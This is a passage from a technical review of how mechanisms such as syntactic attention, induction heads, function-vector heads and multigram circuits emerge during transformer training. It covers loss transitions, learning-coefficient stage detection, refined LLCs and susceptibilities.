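*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), the grammar study co-authored by Saphra, examines BERT, a masked language model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Earlier researchers had found attention heads in fully trained BERT models that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues scored this syntactic attention by how often the best head for each relation attended most to the right word.

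They dated each transition by the point where a curve f bends upward most sharply:

break = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a chosen number of steps. In all three of their runs, syntactic attention jumped during a steep fall in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, accuracy rose on BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself".

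The order suggests that the grammar depends on the attention. But across 25 finished BERT models trained from different random seeds, syntactic attention did not correlate with either grammar or loss. To settle the question, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words, or rewarded it in other runs. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

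| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When this attention was suppressed throughout training, the model's grammar never improved suddenly. This is much better evidence that the improvement depends on the attention than the order of the two jumps is. The suppressed model still scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had learned some grammar by other means. Promoting the attention didn't raise final accuracy on BLiMP and made the loss much worse. The penalty also restricts attention between related words whatever its purpose, and Chen and colleagues accept that the structure responsible may be one closely related to the one they scored.

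The effect of the penalty depended on when it was lifted. A model freed from it after 3,000 steps developed syntactic attention sooner and more strongly than usual, but its advantage in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps. When the penalty lasted much longer, the usual jump in syntactic attention never happened. Results were worst when the penalty was lifted at around 6,000 steps, while the suppressed model was going through a different transition, apparently towards using more distant context. Knowing when transitions happen could therefore help researchers avoid disrupting them, even if it doesn't help them find a mechanism.

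### What the transitions contributed

None of these transitions led researchers to an unknown mechanism. Several members of Olsson's team had already explained induction heads in two-layer models, and Singh and colleagues started from that circuit. Chen and colleagues took the idea of syntactic attention and the way to measure it from work on fully trained models.

Researchers who have a score for identifying induction heads can find them without the training history. Tom Lieberum applied the induction-head criterion to the finished GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads in both, which he reported in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scoring 200 training snapshots instead of only the finished model would have shown when the heads formed, but it would have taken up to 200 times as much compute.

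The bump helped reveal what the heads were for. Chris Olah, one of Olsson's coauthors, first noticed it in a two-layer model. He had the idea of checking which tokens' losses changed most across the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning. The transition therefore narrowed down which data to examine, but not which components. The same approach could work for an unknown mechanism, since the examples that improve most during a transition are a clue to what the model has just learned.

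Looking only at heads that form during the transition can also miss relevant ones. In the six-layer model without MLP blocks, one head developed in the second half of training, long after the bump. Ablating it affects predictions much as undoing the transition would, though it isn't an induction head. Olsson and colleagues found it by ablating every head but couldn't explain it.

As in Pythia-1B, single ablations understated the importance of redundant heads in Singh and colleagues' finished model. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in its second layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other one barely lowered it. Keeping only one of these heads at a time was much more informative. The model reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest head, and several others also did well alone. This test found the redundancy without any earlier checkpoints.

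### Function-vector heads

Few-shot learning is the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Many researchers had attributed it to induction heads, but Olsson and colleagues mainly measured the fall in loss over a long text, which is not the same as few-shot learning.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had shown that extracting such an encoding and adding it to the model's computation can make the model perform the task. For example, adding a vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when its prompt contains no examples of them.

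To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They computed this score and an induction score for the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

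Heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so removing the top induction heads can also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt it badly. In their smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

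On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The original finding about loss over long texts may therefore stand, but the famous transition does not mark when the heads that matter most for few-shot learning in large models form.

Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared suddenly around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and climbed gradually until the end of training. A researcher who looked for function-vector heads at the sharpest change would have searched the wrong part of training.

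The early transition might still have led researchers to some of the heads that later became important for few-shot learning. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. A shortlist made at step 1,000 would have included these heads, but with the wrong description of what they do in the finished model.

Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. The loss masking in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), which suppresses induction behaviour throughout training, is one way to try this.

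Even "function-vector head" may be too broad a category. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tests candidate heads in three Pythia models and divides them into writers and cancellers.

### Predicting when induction heads form

For this one mechanism, researchers can now estimate the date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of batch size and context length. They took the point where the prefix-matching score begins its rise and fitted the formula

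U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of training steps, B the number of sequences in a batch, C the number of tokens in each sequence, and T a constant of about 574,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by about 35%. The size of the model made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986.

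Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about step 390. That is earlier than Yin and Steinhardt's step 1,000, but the formula predicts when the rise starts, and they looked at only eight checkpoints. The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models. For their batches of about a million tokens and contexts of 8,192 tokens, it predicts a transition at about 370 million tokens, but they saw it between 1 and 3 billion. Their learning rate was still warming up for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain some of the delay, and their contexts were longer than those used to fit the formula.

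The training data determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens offered an opportunity to copy and copying was right at least 30% of the time. They never formed when copying was right only 10% of the time, no matter how many tokens offered the opportunity.

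A developer could use a formula like this to decide when to save checkpoints more often, with almost no extra work. The formula doesn't identify which heads to examine, and Aoyama and colleagues could fit it only because they already had a score for induction heads. They note that batch size has a similar effect on when syntactic attention appears, so formulas for other mechanisms may be possible, but each would first need a score for its mechanism.

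## Stages detected from the learning coefficient in small transformers

Because an LLC curve requires no score for a known mechanism, it could reveal stages that nobody has thought to look for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They divided each training run into stages using only the LLC curve, then searched the models for changes that happened at the same time. The title of the 2025 journal version has "and" in place of "Drives", which suits the evidence better because they showed that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in the models, but not that either causes the other.

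The larger model is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3.4 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The team chose this architecture because Olsson and colleagues had already studied induction heads in it. The smaller model has MLP blocks and about 52,000 parameters. It learned to solve linear regression problems over 500,000 steps.

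### The boundary rule

To find the stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve through the estimates, and computed the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope is zero, as at a peak or trough. They also placed one where the curve nearly levels off on its way up or down, provided the slope is closer to zero there than at neighbouring checkpoints and its size is below a chosen tolerance.

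The rule uses the logarithm of training time because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. The slope against log time equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number, so a rise of 0.001 per step counts as a slope of 1 at step 1,000 but 40 at step 40,000. This scaling doesn't move true peaks and troughs, but it makes the rule less likely to treat a slow drift late in training as a pause.

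The stages depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance. Once researchers choose these, they can find the boundaries automatically, but they still have to work out what happened in each stage.

### Five stages in a language model

The rule divided the language model's training into five stages:

| Steps | Share of training | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
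| 0–900 | 2% | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | 11% | Uses position and learns common short sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | 4% | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | 17% | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | 66% | None |

In the first 900 steps, the model learned bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. For example, it got better at predicting "out" after "ab". Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with how often each token follows each other token in the training data. The match was closest around the end of the stage, when the model's cross-entropy was 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. They suspect that this boundary was clear partly because their vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens. With a larger vocabulary, each bigram would be rarer.

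Until then, the model had barely used its positional embedding, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text. Setting these vectors to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. During the second stage, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux" and "Python". To check that it wasn't just getting better at using context generally, the team compared its loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with its loss at the same position in ordinary text.

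The structure of the positional embedding also changed. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94% of the variation among the position vectors, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The vectors seemed to lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, which would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

The induction circuit formed over the next two stages. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token from step 6,500 to step 17,000. Two second-layer heads began to attend like induction heads after step 8,500, and the model's in-context learning improved at the same time. The LLC curve therefore divided the circuit's formation into two parts, even though the LLC is computed without any information about induction heads.

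Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage, which covers two-thirds of training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study that uses the same five stages, still lists the main developmental changes in that stage as undetermined. For the other four stages, earlier work on transformers offered good guesses about what to measure. For example, Olsson and colleagues had found that models with no attention layers learn bigrams. In the last stage, where researchers had no good guess, knowing when the stage began and ended didn't lead them to a mechanism. There may also have been little to find, or several smaller changes that the LLC curve did not separate. Hoogland and colleagues could not draw conclusions about further divisions because the LLC estimates were too noisy late in training.

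They repeated the training with different random seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the order of the data. The first four stages appeared in all five runs. In three of the runs, the rule split the last stage further. This is good evidence that the early boundaries aren't specific to one run, though their detailed account of what happened in each stage applies to the main run.

A one-layer version of the model was harder to interpret. At step 900 it switched from using bigrams to using positions and longer sequences, as the two-layer model had, and the LLC curve had a boundary there. But the curve had an earlier boundary at about step 400, after which the LLC fell until step 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this fall closely. A researcher guided by the curve would have had an extra period to examine without knowing whether anything important happened in it.

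### Heads that connect before they behave

The induction circuit left a trace in the weights well before it affected the model's attention or predictions. A second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output only if it reads from the directions that the first-layer head writes to. Hoogland and colleagues measured this overlap with a composition score:

score = ‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix that determines what the first-layer head writes, and M is the matrix the second-layer head uses to match queries with keys. The bars denote the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score depends only on the weights, so no text has to pass through the model.

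The two heads that later became induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900, but their characteristic attention pattern did not appear until after step 8,500, about 15% of the training run later. If researchers could recognise such connections as they formed, they could shortlist the second-layer heads long before any behavioural test revealed an induction circuit.

But the team already knew which heads to follow. Their published comparison includes only one other second-layer head, so it's unclear how well early scores would have distinguished the future induction heads from the rest. Early scores would also have been a poor way to identify the previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit. The two future induction heads at first composed with several first-layer heads, and their composition scores with those that did not become previous-token heads fell only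 in later stages.

The LLC curve showed roughly when in training to look, and the composition scores pointed to the heads. A researcher could compute all 64 scores between the two layers at any checkpoint, including the last, without estimating the LLC. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurs.

### Regression and the falling coefficient

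Each input to the regression model contains up to eight examples. An example consists of four numbers (x) and a result (y), which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights are different for every input, so the model has to infer them from the earlier examples to predict the next result.

The LLC curve again gave five stages, which appeared in all five runs with very little variation. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to answer close to zero whatever the examples showed, which is the best it can do without using them because the weights average zero. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, from step 40,000 to 126,000 and from 126,000 to 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The team found no significant change in the last 180,000 steps.

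The LLC fell sharply between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues found a possible reason in the layer normalization, which rescales the model's vectors and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Many of these weights shrank to zero, especially in the normalization just before the output. When a coordinate's weight is zero, the coordinate no longer varies with the input, so changing the next layer's parameters that read it has little effect on the loss, which lowers the LLC. By the end, the model computed its prediction from only a handful of the 64 coordinates.

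The collapse happened even though the team used no weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero. They think it explains at least part of the fall in the LLC, but they don't know whether it explains all of it, or how small a weight must be before it stops mattering. The embedding and some of the attention patterns also became simpler. If the explanation is right, researchers could take a falling LLC as a sign that a model is becoming easier to analyse, because fewer of its parameters affect what it does.

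They have no comparable explanation for the fall in the language model's LLC between steps 6,500 and 8,500, when previous-token heads were beginning to form. They suggest it may involve interaction between heads and recommend studying the stage with mechanistic interpretability. So even a stage with a known mechanism can include an LLC change that the mechanism does not explain.

Small transformers that learn to sort lists of numbers show how difficult these falls can be to interpret. A model with one attention head sorts perfectly by about step 100, but its LLC falls around step 1,000, as a more regular pattern appears in what the head copies. Accuracy stays at 100%, so a behavioural test would miss this change. In a model with two heads, the LLC falls as the heads divide the range of numbers between them. This division may not explain the fall, because the LLC also falls, though less, in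 the model with one head. When the training data contain noise, the two heads settle into opposing roles and the LLC doesn't fall. A fall may therefore be a reason to inspect a model, but it doesn't identify the kind of change, and some reorganisations of attention heads happen without one.

### Changes within a stage

Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to be separated by plateaus in the LLC curve. In their regression model, several smaller changes happened within a single stage, from step 1,000 to step 40,000. Early in this stage, the model's predictions improved for the first few examples in an input but temporarily got worse for later ones. At around step 23,000, the improvement from seeing more examples late in an input levelled off, while the improvement over the first few continued. Near the end of the stage, the embedding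 began to collapse and several heads settled into fixed attention patterns. These changes probably involved several mechanisms, but a researcher who treated the stage as one event would look for only one.

The LLC for a whole model also doesn't show which part of the model changed. In the language model, the attention weights make up only about 16% of the parameters, and most of the rest convert tokens to vectors and back. A change in the LLC could come from any of these parameters. Researchers compute refined LLCs for one component or one kind of data to narrow this down.

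### Comparison with loss and curvature

An LLC curve is worth computing only if measurements that take less compute would miss the stages it shows. In the regression model, the test loss clearly shows two of the four boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, so the LLC added the other two, at steps 126,000 and 320,000.

Hoogland and colleagues also measured the model's curvature using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They tracked its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and its largest eigenvalues, which are the curvatures in the steepest directions. These statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries, fewer than the loss did. They also moved differently from the LLC. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000, curvature rose after falling along with the LLC. The team attributes this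 to the steepest directions, which they say dominate the curvature statistics and hide the changes in degeneracy.

They report this comparison only for the regression model, and it may not carry over to the language model because they used different sampler settings there. For a direction with curvature h = 0.1, the correct contribution is ½. The earlier formula gives about 0.17 at the regression settings (nβ = 66.7, γ = 13.3) and only about 0.01 at the language model settings (nβ = 21.7, γ = 100). At the language model settings, the contribution of a fairly flat direction is nearly proportional to its curvature, so the language model's curve may partly track curvature, which the true LLC doesn't measure. The boundaries are still valid, since they matched real changes in the model, but measuring curvature directly might also have found them.

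### What the curve costs

Training the language model took about 6 hours on an A100 GPU, and estimating its LLC across checkpoints took about 200 hours. At each checkpoint, the team ran 20 sampling chains of 200 steps each, using the same batch size as in training. Each estimate therefore took 4,000 steps, 8% as many as the whole training run.

The extra seeds used fewer chains. Estimating the learning coefficient then took about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips, compared with about 1.5 hours to train each model. Much of the original 200 hours was probably unnecessary for finding boundaries, because the first four stages still appeared every time. Estimates for the regression model took up to 72 CPU hours per run.

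Even the version that uses less compute still uses a lot for finding heads in a model this small. With 16 heads, there are 65,536 possible combinations to remove, and a researcher could test every one on the finished model, using a batch of 100 texts each time, with less than 4% of the compute behind the 200-hour curve. This exhaustive search would find redundant groups of heads as well as important single ones. The curve provides a history of training, which the search can't, but ablation is clearly the better choice if the aim is only to find which heads matter in the finished language model.

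The comparison changes with scale because each additional head doubles the number of combinations. Hoogland and colleagues put the number of sampling steps per estimate at between 100 and 10,000, and expect it not to depend on the size of the model. They also point out that if checkpoints are spaced evenly in log time, their number grows only with the logarithm of the length of training. For a model trained for a million steps, a curve with 100 checkpoints and 4,000 sampling steps at each would take 400,000 sampling steps, or 40% as many steps as training. That is still a lot of compute for a large model, but a much smaller share than in these experiments.

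### Structure that disappears

A search of the finished model can't recover a solution that training has replaced. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a replacement in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They used the same kind of regression problem with a larger transformer, of about 2.65 million parameters, but drew the hidden weights from a fixed list, where each set of weights is a task. The lists ranged from one task to 32,768. In another run, they generated new weights for every input.

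A model can solve these problems in two ways. It can memorise the list and work out which task best fits the examples. Its estimate of the hidden weights is then an average of the tasks t₁, ..., t_M, in which task m has weight

p_m ∝ exp(−(total squared error of task m on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. If one task's squared error is larger by 1 than another's, it gets about 55 times less weight. The other way is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights directly to the examples:

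estimated weights = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X contains the inputs seen so far, Y contains their results, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression also works on tasks that aren't on the list. Memorising gives a lower loss on the listed tasks, but its advantage shrinks as the list gets longer.

Models trained on only a few tasks memorised them without first approaching ridge regression. With 362 or more tasks, the models learned something close to ridge regression and kept it. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first moved towards ridge regression, then shifted to memorising. The model with 128 tasks performed best on new tasks at step 14,700 of 150,000 and had lost much of this ability by the end of training. Someone who studied only the final model would find behaviour close to memorising and could not tell from its performance that it had once approximated a general method.

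Carroll and colleagues explain the switch with the free energy formula. With a task list of intermediate length, memorising has a lower loss but a higher LLC than ridge regression, so a Bayesian learner would prefer ridge regression at first and memorising once it had enough data. To test this, they estimated the LLCs of fully trained models. The LLC of the memorising models rose with the length of the list and passed that of ridge regression at around the length where the temporary solution first appeared, as predicted.

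Two results fit less well. The LLC of the memorising models stopped rising above 32 tasks, so these models may have memorised their lists only approximately. The theory also predicts that models should eventually memorise any finite list, yet those with long lists showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training and limited model capacity, but leave the question open.

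Carroll and colleagues detected the temporary solution by testing each checkpoint on new tasks, which requires suspecting that a general solution might exist. They also used a method that needs no such guess. They collected the outputs of all their models at all checkpoints and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The second direction separated ridge regression from memorising, although they had given the analysis no information about either. This method uses only the models' predictions, so it avoids the computation required for LLC sampling. However, the same analysis can produce similar turning points from a random walk, and they trusted theirs only because the tests on new tasks agreed.

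Missing a discarded solution may not matter much to someone who only wants to explain the finished model, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what else training can produce, or why the model contains parts that no longer seem useful. Carroll and colleagues compared outputs and did not trace components, so they couldn't tell whether parts of the ridge solution survived inside the memorising models.

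Transient structure can also mislead researchers who use stages to decide where to look. In the model with 128 tasks, an explanation based on step 14,700 would not describe how the finished model behaves, even though that step would look like an ideal place to examine a newly completed mechanism. What replaces a transient mechanism is also not always one of the obvious alternatives. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* examines transformers that learn from their context and later stop using in-context learning as their main strategy. They end up with a hybrid that combines information in the context with associations stored in the weights, so researchers who expected the final model to rely on only one of these sources would misdescribe it.

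## From a detected stage to a mechanism

Hoogland and colleagues couldn't explain why the LLC of their two-layer language model fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) returned to the same training run and its five stages, and found a circuit nobody had described before. This is the best example of a stage leading researchers to a mechanism, though the stage was only one of several clues.

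### LLCs for single heads and kinds of data

A refined LLC measures degeneracy in one part of the model, for one kind of data, or both. To refine it by component, researchers freeze every parameter outside a component C, such as an attention head. To refine it by data, they compute the loss on some other data q′, such as computer code. With both refinements, the definition is

λ(C, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

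where vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of C's weights that change the loss on q′ by less than ε. This is the same exponent as before. If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). For a head with a refined LLC of 20, each halving of the tolerance cuts the volume by a factor of about a million.

The estimator also stays the same, except that SGLD moves only the component's weights and computes the loss on batches from q′. Wang and colleagues pulled the sampler towards the checkpoint more strongly than Hoogland and colleagues, so these estimates may also partly measure curvature. At the end of training, the heads ranked similarly on both measures. Wang and colleagues think the order of the heads is right but don't vouch for the values themselves.

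### Heads with similar curves do similar jobs

The refined LLC curves of the model's 16 heads start out alike and then diverge. Wang and colleagues labeled the heads independently of these curves by replacing each head's output with its average and collecting the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. The first layer has two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and five "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, sometimes with a gap, as in "more ... than". The second layer has two induction heads and six multigram heads.

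A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, reproduced these labels exactly from the curves when it divided the first layer's heads into three groups and the second's into two. This match is limited evidence for the labels, because each layer had only eight curves and the team chose the number of groups by eye. Other algorithms sometimes grouped the heads differently. But the groups mostly carried over to three further training runs, with a few heads in the wrong group.

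If the grouping is reliable, a researcher could start with one head from each of the five groups instead of all 16. But the curves don't show what any group does, and heads within a group can have different specialities. Ablation scores tracked over training also distinguished several of these types with less compute, but the refined LLC was better at picking out the current-token head and one of the induction heads.

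### An induction head that favours code

The two induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7, both in the second layer (Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero). At the end of training, they had almost the same refined LLC when it was measured on ordinary training data. When it was measured on code from GitHub, 1:6 had a much higher refined LLC than 1:7, so the team predicted that 1:6 had partly specialised in patterns common in code.

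To check, they looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most when they ablated each head. For head 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters. This supports the prediction, but comparing examples doesn't show that code in the training data caused the specialisation.

The code curves also showed that head 1:7 developed several thousand steps before head 1:6. Ablating one head at a time confirmed that the two began contributing to in-context learning at different times. Both heads fell within a single stage of the whole-model LLC curve, so a researcher who relied on that curve would have missed the gap.

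### How the multigram circuit came to light

Wang and colleagues reached the new circuit in six steps:

1. Single heads can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in both layers. The two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until around the third stage (steps 6,500 to 8,500), so the team expected heads to begin coordinating there.
2. They guessed that this coordination would displace what the heads had learned about simpler multigrams. To test the guess, they computed refined LLCs using the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer as the data.
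3. Around the third stage, these curves began to diverge from those for ordinary text. The relative fall was largest in ten heads. Five of them were the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which were taking on other roles. The other five were the first-layer multigram heads. This was a surprise, because ablations showed that they mainly served multigrams throughout training.
4. The team compared what one of these heads, 0:7, did at different checkpoints. At step 8,500, ablating it damaged simple sequences such as the pieces of "transformation". By the end of training, it damaged the closing of brackets and quotation marks, the speciality of head 1:5 in the second layer.
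5. They tested whether 1:5 depended on the first-layer multigram heads. They replaced those heads' outputs with averages, recorded what 1:5 then produced, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. The model became worse at closing brackets that contained a quotation, and this effect appeared when 0:7 was expected to change roles. For brackets with nothing nested inside, the effect was small by the end of training.
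6. They computed composition scores, as Hoogland and colleagues had for the induction circuit. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads rose together during the fourth stage, while those between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads fell.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the two layers memorise simple multigrams separately until around the end of the third stage. The first-layer heads then forget some of these multigrams and begin to support the second layer, which takes on more complex patterns. Some simple patterns also move between layers. For example, head 0:0 predicts the "ago" in "years ago" at step 8,500, but head 1:0 predicts it at the end of training.

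The evidence is strongest for brackets, because the fifth step directly tested the dependence of head 1:5. For the other five second-layer heads, the evidence consists of composition scores and examples of patterns that moved.

### How much the stage narrowed the search

The third stage covers 4% of training, so it greatly reduced the period to examine, but the circuit wasn't finished when the stage ended. At step 8,500, head 0:7 was still performing its earlier function, and the composition scores rose only in the fourth stage. A researcher who examined only the checkpoint at the boundary would have found two layers still working largely independently. The third and fourth stages together cover 21% of training.

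The team also had reasons besides the LLC curve to look there. They expected coordination because the model had begun to go beyond one-layer behaviour, which comparing its predictions with those of the one-layer model can show without the LLC. They also relied on earlier work about what one attention head can and can't compute.

The curves for individual heads were more useful for identifying components. Ten of the 16 heads stood out, and knowledge of the existing roles reduced these to the five first-layer multigram heads. Ten heads drawn at random would include all five only about 6% of the time. However, the ten included none of the six second-layer multigram heads, which are also part of the circuit. The full circuit contains 11 of the model's 16 heads (69%), so no method could have narrowed the list much.

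We can't estimate a survival probability from this case, because it is a single success and the team used the same curves both to propose the circuit and to help decide which heads belonged to it. To estimate it, they would need several circuits identified by other means and a count of how often the curves picked out the right heads.

The third stage doesn't always appear. Hoogland and colleagues saw it in all five of their runs, but in some of Wang and colleagues' extra runs, the whole-model LLC never fell during this period. The refined LLCs of the multigram heads, however, began to fall after the second stage in every run. So curves for individual heads may reveal a change that a whole-model stage detector misses.

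The LLC did have an advantage over curvature here, because curvature alone would not have marked the start of the period that mattered. Wang and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one between the second and third stages.

A search of the finished model could probably have found much of this result. Ablating its 16 heads one at a time shows that both 0:7 and 1:5 matter for brackets, and the test in the fifth step works at the final checkpoint. But only the earlier checkpoints could show that 0:7 once had a different function.

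The refined curves also took more compute. Wang and colleagues drew 800 samples per head, so one estimate for all 16 heads took 12,800 sampling steps. Estimates at four checkpoints would take more steps than the 50,000-step training run. Even the exhaustive ablation of the finished model, with 100 texts per combination of heads, would take less compute than the refined estimates at two checkpoints.

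Exhaustive ablation is impossible in larger models, but refined LLCs also become compute-intensive because the compute they need grows with the number of heads. In a model with 1,000 heads, even 100 samples per head would require 100,000 sampling steps at each checkpoint.

### Susceptibilities

Refined LLCs measure how a component behaves on one kind of data or another. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how its behaviour would shift if the data changed slightly. They mix a small share h of new data q′, such as legal text, into the training data q:

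q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Let φ be the rise in average loss when only component C's weights move away from their trained values. The component's susceptibility to the new data is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the kind of distribution that SGLD samples. Apart from a constant factor, this is the rate at which the component's refined LLC changes as the data shift.

Researchers don't have to retrain the model to compute it. The data enter the distribution only through the factor exp(−nβ × loss), so differentiating with respect to h gives a covariance:

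χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the original data and L′ the loss on the new data. Samples drawn with the original data are enough. To get the susceptibility for a single token in its context, they replace L′ with the loss on that token.

Suppose a head's weights can change in two equally likely ways. One raises the average loss by 0.02 and the loss on a particular token by 0.50, and the other changes neither. The covariance between the average loss and the token's loss minus that average is 0.0024, so the susceptibility is −0.0024. Damaging the head worsens this prediction, so the head probably helps to make it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If damaging the head made the token more likely, the susceptibility would be positive, which they call "suppression".

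They computed susceptibilities for the same two-layer model and applied principal component analysis to each layer. The first direction explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out the heads of the induction circuit, along with the current-token head, in all four training runs, according to *Embryology of a Language Model*. This analysis needs only one checkpoint, so it can find a circuit without information about stages.

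### The spacing fin

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows susceptibilities through training. Each token in context has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. A method called UMAP plots the tokens so that those with similar lists lie close together. The paper plots them at four checkpoints, near the ends of the first, third, fourth and fifth stages.

The points form a long, thin shape that thickens as the induction circuit develops. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that complete a repeated sequence separate from the others, and the share of variation along the second direction rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. This was a useful check because the team already knew when that circuit formed.

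They then looked for other large changes and found one they hadn't known about. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, had split off from the main body. It later rejoined the body as a projection they call the spacing fin. Tokens in the fin come after other spacing tokens, and those further out tend to follow longer runs, some hundreds of tokens long. The model therefore seems to distinguish spacing tokens by how many others come right before them, and perhaps to count them.

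The team can't fully explain how the model does this. The pictures narrowed the data to examine from eight categories of token to one, but they didn't rule out any of the 16 heads, and the structure doesn't obviously belong to a small subset of them. Head 0:0 might be one place to start. At step 8,500, Wang and colleagues saw it spread its attention across the single spaces in a text, which it had largely stopped doing by the end of training.

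The fin is also visible in the finished model, so a researcher could have found it without earlier checkpoints. Those checkpoints help date it, because they show that the average susceptibility of spacing tokens began to fall around step 1,000. The pattern recurs across four training runs, but its prominence probably depends on the tokenizer, which often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

### Stages predicted from a grammar

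In these studies, researchers detected a change and then had to work out what the model had learned. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) started from theory instead, using an artificial language with a fully known grammar.

Each sentence starts as a hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. Each of these expands in the same way, and a third round produces between 8 and 27 tokens. The model has to predict the last token from all the earlier ones. Local clues can mislead, because three neighbouring tokens may come from a single three-way expansion or span two expansions.

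The inside-outside algorithm is the best possible method for this task. Its inside pass works up from the tokens, computing how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of text. Its outside pass works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out false matches and predict the missing token.

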